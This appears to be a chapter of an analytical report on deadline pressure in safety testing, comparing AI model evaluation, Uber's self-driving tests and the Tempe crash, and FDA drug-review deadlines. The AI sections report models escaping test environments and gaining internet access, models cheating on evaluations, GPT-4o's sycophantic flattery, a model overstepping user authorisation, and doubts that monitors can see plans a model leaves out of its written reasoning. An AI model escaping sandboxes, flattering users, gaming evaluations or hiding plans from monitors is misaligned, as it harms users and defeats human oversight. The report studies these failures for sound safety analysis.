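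Cost can also limit a test. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them might cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper but would expose other people's systems to the test.

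In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a September New York Times report that DT Next reprinted. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

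The Times had seen some of the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than recollection alone, though the employees remained anonymous. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and was strengthening security in research and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) supports part of the warning. It reports that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

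It is much less certain that better monitoring would have prevented the July break-in. In September another OpenAI model got past safeguards that the company had added after July, so spending more time on precautions does not guarantee that they work. The employees' warnings also concerned precautions taken during tests, which a company can neglect without running fewer trials. The reports are therefore better evidence of pressure to keep to a schedule than of any harm that pressure caused.

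The durations in these reports are difficult to compare because they measure different activities.

| Model or period | Reported time | What the time covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | More than 6 months | All work to make the model safer after training |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 1 week | Evaluations for catastrophic risks |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Nearly 4 months | Red teaming by outsiders, partly after launch |
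| o3, 2025 | Days | Evaluations by staff and outside groups |
| Leading models, 2026 | Days, previously weeks | Tests by some outside groups |

A cut from six months to one week would be 96 percent, but only the six months included repairs. Measuring the change in test effort would require the number of trials, the computing budget and the hours of expert work for each model. The direction of the change is easier to establish. Reuters also reported, in an August 2026 article carried by The Standard, that OpenAI had greatly sped up its vetting of new models over the previous few years as competition intensified.

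### Automation and early versions

OpenAI disputes that faster testing is worse testing. It told the Financial Times that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up.

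The revised framework tests models in two stages. Every model it covers first goes through automated evaluations, for which the company sets in advance the score levels that would suggest a dangerous ability. The Safety Advisory Group then reads the results. If the scores are below those levels, the group may recommend no further action or ask for a "deep dive", which can include expert red teaming, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations.

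This saves expert time as long as the automated tests rarely miss a dangerous model. If they miss one in ten dangerous models, and the group orders deep dives only after a warning score, the experts will never see the missed models, however good the experts are. The framework partly guards against this by calling for periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests still measure the right things. A developer could run the old and new procedures on the same model and publish both sets of results to show that automation had not weakened the testing.

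Automation can also produce results faster than people can read them. Reuters reported that before July 2026, OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and employees struggled to keep up with the data. METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, described in the previous section, showed that results can depend heavily on whether somebody notices that a model cheated. If review is the bottleneck, running more automated trials adds little.

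OpenAI has responded by giving some of the reading to other AI systems. Since August 2026, detectors have inspected the internal activity of its more capable models during training and testing with tools, and passed anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it wrote down. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack its own research environment to test whether they can escape.

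The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it watches. With a fixed budget, a team that could have run 3,000 trials could run 2,500 with monitoring, and the upper bound after a clean result would rise from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Catching cheating and escapes is worth that small loss of precision. But OpenAI officials have acknowledged doubts about how reliable a model's written reasoning is, because some early research suggests that a model may omit its plans to break rules. A monitoring model could also share blind spots with a closely related model it checks.

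People still have to check that an automated test measures what it should. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on the medical test HealthBench in the model's documentation, because the earlier evaluations had used a wrong configuration. Repeating an automated test does not reveal such an error, since every run has the same fault. OpenAI did not attribute the mistake to haste.

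OpenAI's other main reply was that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. In a post on external testing, the company says it gives outside organisations early checkpoints, some of its own results and versions with fewer safeguards, which let outsiders see what the underlying model can do. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should happen during training, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before any launch.

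"Nearly identical" is a weaker assurance than it sounds, since small changes late in a model's development can alter its behaviour. OpenAI discovered this two weeks after the Financial Times report.

### The sycophancy update

Between 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

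The update had gone through OpenAI's usual review. It generally scored well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update despite these doubts and later described this as the wrong call.

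Unlike the launch of GPT-4o, this case did not involve hurried testing, at least by OpenAI's account, which mentions no deadline. More testing of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose 55 percent of users prefer a flattering model to the old one. A trial with 100 users would typically find a figure between 45 and 65 percent, and one with 10,000 users would find a figure between 54 and 56 percent. The larger trial measures users' preferences much more precisely but is no better at detecting whether the model flatters them.

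Part of the problem was that training and testing used similar information. One change in the update rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. The A/B test also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they used the model. A model trained to please users is likely to do well on a test of whether they are pleased. Goodhart's law applied to both training and release, and only a test that measured something else could have exposed the problem.

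OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time, so the decision to release the update rested on good results for other qualities. The company had evaluations for some related problems, such as deception and made-up facts, but it had mostly used them to track progress rather than to block a launch.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. This weakens the argument for relying on tests of a checkpoint that is nearly identical to the final model. The updated GPT-4o was largely the same model as before, and mathematics test results from either version would probably have applied to both, but sycophancy test results would not have.

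After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let behavioural problems block a launch even when it could not measure them exactly. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release. Hands-on testing is slow and hard to score, so the multitask model predicts that a team rewarded for speed will neglect it.

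A company should not necessarily side with uneasy experts over its data. The doubts about this update look important in hindsight, but OpenAI does not say how often its experts had felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine. If that happened with most updates, letting any doubt stop a launch would cause many needless delays. A company could reduce this problem by asking the experts to spend a few more days working out what bothers them, and then writing a test for it.

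### When a rival is less careful

The race models suggest that one company's cuts to safety give others a reason to follow. When OpenAI announced the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, it said it might "adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework's narrower wording allows OpenAI to adjust the level of safeguards it requires in the area of danger concerned, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and does not mention reducing tests.

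OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has developed or released such a system. It may then adjust its safeguards only if it publicly acknowledges the adjustment and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. These conditions come from version 2 of the framework. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

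The argument for the provision is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help from another. If a rival's model already explains how to make a certain poison, OpenAI's refusal to explain it mostly hinders chemists with legitimate questions. The provision also requires a public statement, so its use is easier to check than a shortened test, which a company can keep private.

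OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's sets no fixed minimum, however. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective. If the rival then dropped to 20, OpenAI could drop to 21. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself. The condition also becomes easier to meet as the rival's system becomes more dangerous, because each further relaxation then adds less to the overall risk.

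Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models in ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The conditions about public acknowledgement apply only to the formal adjustment, so outsiders may struggle to tell how much a competitor's conduct influenced a particular release.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work for safety. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. The company's statement refers to a pause in training, though Reuters described it as a pause in testing. Some evaluations of OpenAI's upcoming model Astra continued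 under stricter security, and the company moved safety work to the new environments first.

The pause depended on work meeting new requirements, whereas the tests for GPT-4o had to fit a launch date that was already set. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there." Under such a rule, a team cannot get its work approved sooner by leaving out part of what is required, though it may still press for weaker requirements.

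The delays were fairly short. On 7 August OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities, the most dangerous level in its framework. It had released the model by 22 September, less than seven weeks later. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for another 11 days, after a model in training used a configuration fault to gain limited internet access on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

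On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its researchers had raised. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the model was more persistent than its predecessors in completing tasks. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between staying within those limits and avoiding laziness when a task becomes difficult.

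This is good evidence that OpenAI's release gate can stop a model with commercial value. A company that looked only at completed tasks might have preferred the new version. But it is hard to generalise from the decision, partly because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and so gave up less by holding back its successor than it would have with nothing else to sell. The company was also under unusual scrutiny, and its announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet the US president. It is still unknown how OpenAI would treat a similar result under less scrutiny and with a rival about to launch.

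OpenAI wrote in November that its new requirements slow its releases, but it did not say by how much. The requirements include safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The company at least acknowledged a downside, which it had largely avoided doing in its earlier replies about automation.

In August, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were releasing some models more slowly or to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

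Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he considers six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is about half the lead. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

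Delaying the start of training does not by itself lengthen testing before release. If Anthropic kept the original launch date, the delay would leave six weeks less for the remaining work, including testing. The delay helps if the launch also moves back, or if the company uses the weeks before training to prepare better tests and security.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it went public. Investors did not obviously punish the company for slowing down, which executives who set tight launch dates might have feared. Other news may have moved the price, however, and one day's trading is weak evidence of how falling behind would affect a company in the long run.

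## Self-driving cars and the count of human interventions

The testing of self-driving cars is better documented than testing at AI companies, where much of the evidence comes from anonymous employees. Companies test the cars on public roads, California required them to report a yearly measure of performance, and federal investigators examined one company's internal data after a test car killed a pedestrian.

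The best-known measure is miles per intervention. During testing, a human operator sits in the car and takes over when something seems wrong. The company divides the miles the car drove itself by the number of takeovers. California asked for a similar count of disengagements, in which either the operator or the system switches off self-driving mode. Waymo (2019), formerly Google's self-driving project, reported an average of 5,595 miles between disengagements in 2017. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) gave 2018 averages of 11,154 miles for Waymo and 5,205 for General Motors' Cruise, but warned that the data were self-reported and often misinterpreted.

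The measure appeals to developers because interventions are much more common than crashes. A fleet that drives 20,000 miles a week and needs help every 13 miles gives them about 1,500 interventions a week to learn from. If the routes and the operators' instructions stay the same, a rise in the average number of miles between interventions probably means the software is improving.

### How the average can rise without better driving

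Driving fewer miles does not improve miles per intervention on average, so this metric avoids one weakness of a "no failures" gate, which is easier to pass with less testing. But miles per intervention does improve when the test gets easier or the supervision gets less careful.

The choice of route alone can greatly change the number of miles per intervention. In one week of March 2017, Uber's cars averaged about 0.67 miles per intervention on Scottsdale Road in Arizona and 1.3 on a loop near a university, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. If Uber had split its miles evenly between the two, the overall average would have been 0.88. Driving 90 percent of the miles on the loop would have raised it to 1.19, a gain of about a third with the same software. Fortune (2017) noted in Uber's defence that many of the company's miles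 were in central Pittsburgh, which is arguably harder to drive in than a California highway.

Companies also counted disengagements differently. Google reported 124 for 2016, about one every 5,000 miles, but left out many thousands that it considered routine. If it had included 5,000 of those, the rate would have been about one every 120 miles. Uber once reported 70,165 disengagements in 26,899 miles, or 2.6 per mile, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Robot Cars On Average Required A Human Takeover Every 14 Miles Driven*. Such a wide gap probably reflects differences in the companies' definitions as well as their cars.

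Operators can raise the average number of miles per intervention by waiting longer before they take over. Suppose a car drives 10,000 miles and meets 100 situations that would worry a cautious operator. Left alone, it would handle 95 of them and crash in the other five. The cautious operator takes over 100 times, for an average of 100 miles per intervention, and prevents all five crashes. An operator who waits to see whether the car can handle each situation might take over 20 times. The average rises to 500 miles, but the operator has less time to prevent the five crashes. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by Stanford CIS, thought Uber's 2017 figures suggested that its operators often intervened out of caution, with no crash imminent.

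Developers can get a similar effect by changing when the software hands over control. A system that disengages only in extreme situations has a better average than one that disengages at the first sign of trouble, but it may be more dangerous.

Making a self-driving car brake less readily can also reduce the number of interventions. The blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains that a car cannot brake for everything it might have seen, because some apparent obstacles are only blowing leaves. Suppose the car brakes whenever the software estimates more than a 10 percent chance that an obstacle is real. Raising that threshold to 50 percent prevents many pointless stops, along with the interventions and complaints they cause, but the car will no longer brake for a person if the estimate is 30 percent. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving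 Ubers need human intervention* reports that, besides ordinary and critical interventions, Uber tracked the miles between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

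| Seconds before impact | Events in the car |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label alternates between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", with a predicted path outside the car's lane |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", and the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
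| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also was not designed to handle pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber had designed the one-second suppression to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. It applied when preventing a collision required harder or more abrupt braking than the system's limits allowed. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked up to those limits only if this would prevent the crash. It would not brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe. The system's deceleration limit was 0.71 g, while police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road.

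The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

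That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Such inattention can also make a car look safer by lowering the count of interventions, because an operator who is not watching rarely takes over. This car had driven itself without an intervention for the 19 minutes before the crash.

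Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then removed the second person and had the driver record events on a simpler tablet. Uber described this as an operational decision that allowed it to run more test cars. The tablet made recording more efficient, as the NTSB acknowledged, but it did not replace the second person as an extra observer and a reminder to the driver to pay attention.

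Uber could have compensated by checking on its operators. It had cameras facing them but rarely reviewed the video, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in automated systems that seldom fail. As a car improves, its operator may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining faults, which makes the count of interventions less reliable.

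The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

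### Targets and a planned demonstration

The claim that a metric, a target or a planned demonstration led to any of Uber's decisions comes from journalists. The NTSB did not make that finding.

Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona in March 2018, according to about 100 pages of company documents obtained by The New York Times. The Times article, quoted in Slashdot's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, also described pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. Another passage, quoted by Boing Boing (2018), says that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving unit. The Arizona team wanted to give him a ride without human intervention during a planned visit. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that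 some employees had objected on safety grounds to removing the second operator.

Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal emails. A product document from November 2017 included a request for engineers to develop measures of rider experience, and a limit of one "bad experience" per ride in a demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They later restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

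Some employees believed that a wish to impress Khosrowshahi had partly motivated the decision. In their email, the engineers gave a safety reason, that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other road users if the operator did not take over in time. Uber gave the NTSB a similar explanation. Both motives could have contributed, since fewer false alarms make a ride smoother and, in one respect, safer. The two-day gap is suggestive but does not show which motive mattered more.

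The evidence that the intervention count distorted behaviour is stronger, because it comes from Uber. In a safety report published in November 2018, the company said that some of its ways of measuring progress had created "perverse incentives". Business Insider explains that operators may feel pressure not to take control, even when they should, if managers focus on the miles a car drives without help. Former staff also blamed bonuses paid for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received these bonuses and that it had stopped paying them.

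Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, with two operators per car, Volvo's emergency braking switched on and its own system no longer suppressing braking. It had solved the radar problem by changing its radars' frequency. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars now drove no faster than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

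Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times. If each trip counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one death per 17,000 trips. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 92 million miles, or about one per 8 million trips of that length. The cars could therefore have completed all those trips without a death and still been hundreds of times as deadly as human drivers.

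In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the same zero-failure formula to calculate that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo, which drove 1.2 million miles in California in 2018, would take about 230 years at that pace. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

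The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, but developers change it constantly. The NTSB told the US Department of Transportation that manufacturers' road testing of new technology "cannot serve to demonstrate safety" and called for system safety to be defined before pilot tests begin.

### Simulating dangerous moments more often

Most miles contain nothing dangerous, so a simulator can save time by producing dangerous events more often than in real traffic. Testers then correct for this with the same kind of weighting that Angell and colleagues used for rare harmful answers.

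Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in 2 percent of those cases. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen in one of every ten encounters, each resulting crash is counted as one ten-thousandth of a crash to correct for this. A tester would see about 20 crashes in 10,000 simulated encounters, while ordinary sampling would need about 100 million encounters to produce the same number.

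Real traffic is harder to handle because danger can build up over many small movements by several vehicles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained the simulated vehicles around the test car to choose when to do something dangerous. They trained the vehicles only on the moments that mattered for safety, since they learned almost nothing from uneventful driving. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The researchers also used it to test a real automated car on test tracks among simulated traffic.

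This makes testing more efficient if the simulator is accurate. The weights correct for making dangerous events more common in the simulation, but they cannot correct a wrong assumption about how common those events are on the road. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as in the traffic data, the estimated crash rate will be half the true one. An event that the simulator never produces adds nothing to the estimate. A simulator in which people cross only at crosswalks would have missed the situation in Tempe, however many miles it ran.

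Simulated sensors are another weak point. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a large part of Uber's problem was that its software kept reclassifying what the sensors had detected. A simulator that directly supplies the car's software with a pedestrian's identity and location doesn't test for that problem. Physical tests can check simulation results. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a moving dummy and a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, which supports Volvo's simulation.

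### What replaced disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the count in new rules for self-driving vehicles, which it announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV removed disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. Precautionary takeovers no longer count, so a company doesn't look worse for having cautious test drivers.

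The new measure depends on what companies treat as a malfunction. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. If an attentive operator had braked in time, a company might have classified the event as a precaution and left it out of the count, even though it would have been the most important event of the year.

Companies must also report hard braking and immobilised vehicles, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Hard braking can show that a car notices hazards late. But a developer could reduce the count of hard-braking events by making the car brake less, as Uber did, so regulators need to consider it alongside collisions.

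The rules also require a company to complete at least 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Even if a company completes the 50,000 miles without an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is still one per 17,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that a vehicle matches human drivers' rate. The minimum mileage therefore cannot establish safety by itself, and the DMV also requires a description of the company's safety case.

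Companies that already run driverless services can compare their crash rates directly with those of human drivers. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes per million miles, at several levels of severity, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries or worse. An operator can't improve this figure by waiting longer to take over, and driving fewer miles only makes it less certain. The comparison depends on a fair human benchmark, which is difficult to construct because people fail to report many minor crashes and because driverless cars may use different roads at different times than human drivers do.

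Even 56.7 million miles is too little driving to learn much about deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, that distance would produce about 0.6 deaths, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would more likely than not have none. Crash rates also become available only after a company has put many cars on the road without operators, too late to inform the decision to release the first ones.

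## Drug approvals made close to a deadline

As with driverless cars, much of the harm from a new drug becomes known only after release, but the regulatory record for drugs is far longer. In 1992 the US Congress set a public target for how quickly drug safety reviews should be completed. The worst problems found after approval are easy to count, because the drug leaves the market or gets a stronger warning on its label. Researchers have used this record to study whether drugs approved just before a deadline turned out to be less safe.

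### The review clock

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In the two decades before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, it had no deadline for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained more about delays than rejections. Under the Act, a compromise between the agency, the industry and patients' groups, companies would pay fees so that the agency could hire more reviewers, and the agency would decide on nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline for a standard drug was initially 12 months after submission, then 10 months starting in 1997. The deadline is six months for a priority drug, which treats a condition that has no satisfactory therapy or improves significantly on existing drugs.

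The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average could still exceed the deadline because the FDA can meet it by rejecting a drug, and the company may then try again. In 2024 the median time to approval was 11.7 months, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*.

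The FDA described the deadlines as guidelines and said its managers could miss them. But by 2008 the fees funded about half of its new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Too many late decisions put that money at risk.

The deadlines clearly affected the timing of approvals. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the agency was to approve a drug that was still waiting. Under the six-month deadline, approval of a priority drug was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it was about a twelfth as likely as in the sixth, perhaps because a late drug no longer counts towards the target and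 the agency has less reason to hurry. Before 1992 there was no peak in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 until 1997, then moved to month 10 along with the deadline. Differences in the drugs themselves seem unlikely to explain these patterns.

### A dispute over a few drugs

The first safety comparison, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and his coauthors Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved earlier or later. In the deadline group, 14 percent later left the market for safety reasons or received a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 3 percent of the other drugs. According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, the deadline group included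 the painkiller Vioxx, which came off the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Only 28 percent of the drugs in Carpenter's data were approved then, so the two sides must have classified approvals differently. The classification depends, for example, on whether the review clock restarts when a company resubmits a rejected drug.

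In July the researchers published corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline, 15 percent later had serious safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that the original study had left out four or five boxed warnings, but said "a whole bunch" were missing from the agency's own records, KFF Health News reported.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If deadlines made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. But with so few cases, a few errors in the records can change the conclusion. If four of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11 and 7 percent, and chance could easily explain the difference.

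The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, the company's earlier approvals, the number of existing drugs for the disease and whether the drug had priority. Drugs approved close to a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The reported standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

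Three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious confounders, other differences between the drugs that might explain the result. After correcting for both, they found no statistically significant link with the timing of approval. With two more colleagues, they then used the agency's internal database to study 219 drugs, of which 30 later received boxed warnings and 11 left the market for safety reasons. That study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), again found no link.

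These critics worked for the agency whose reviews were in question, but the small number of drugs is a more important limitation. If half of the 219 drugs were approved close to a deadline, a simple comparison of boxed warnings would detect a tripling of the odds of a warning about three-quarters of the time, but a doubling only about 40 percent of the time. Withdrawals are even rarer than boxed warnings. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a study of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, of which 1.4 percent were withdrawn for safety reasons. Researchers would need about 3,300 drugs, or more than a century of approvals at that pace, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

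A study by Downing and colleagues, summarised in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, followed 222 new medicines for a median of 11.7 years. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety events as the rest, with a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 3.05. This is smaller than Carpenter's estimates, and the FDA's study could easily have missed an effect of about this size, so the two sides' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. However, only three of the 123 safety events were withdrawals. The others were boxed warnings and safety announcements, which reflect varying amounts of harm.

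### Surges in December

Regulators also seem to hurry approvals before certain dates even when nobody has set a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, nearly 19 percent of approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

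Cohen, Gurun and Li think this pattern arises because regulators want to finish pending work before the next period starts. Official targets do not explain the pattern, since they differ from country to country and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, in both the United States and the European Union. For drugs approved in the last ten days of a month, the increase was about 24 percent in the United States and 8 percent in the European Union, though the EU estimate is less certain. December drugs also had more reports in years when December accounted for an unusually large share of approvals. In the US data, each rise of nine percentage points in that share was associated with about 10 percent more reports per drug.

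A reviewer in a hurry could finish just as quickly by rejecting a drug. Cohen and colleagues suggest that hurried reviewers favour approval because agencies publicise how many drugs they approve, and outsiders compare agencies on that number. Nobody can count the injuries that a rejection prevented, and the company will complain about it. They know of no agency where the number of approvals is a formal target, so a metric may influence a safety review even when no one's pay or budget officially depends on it.

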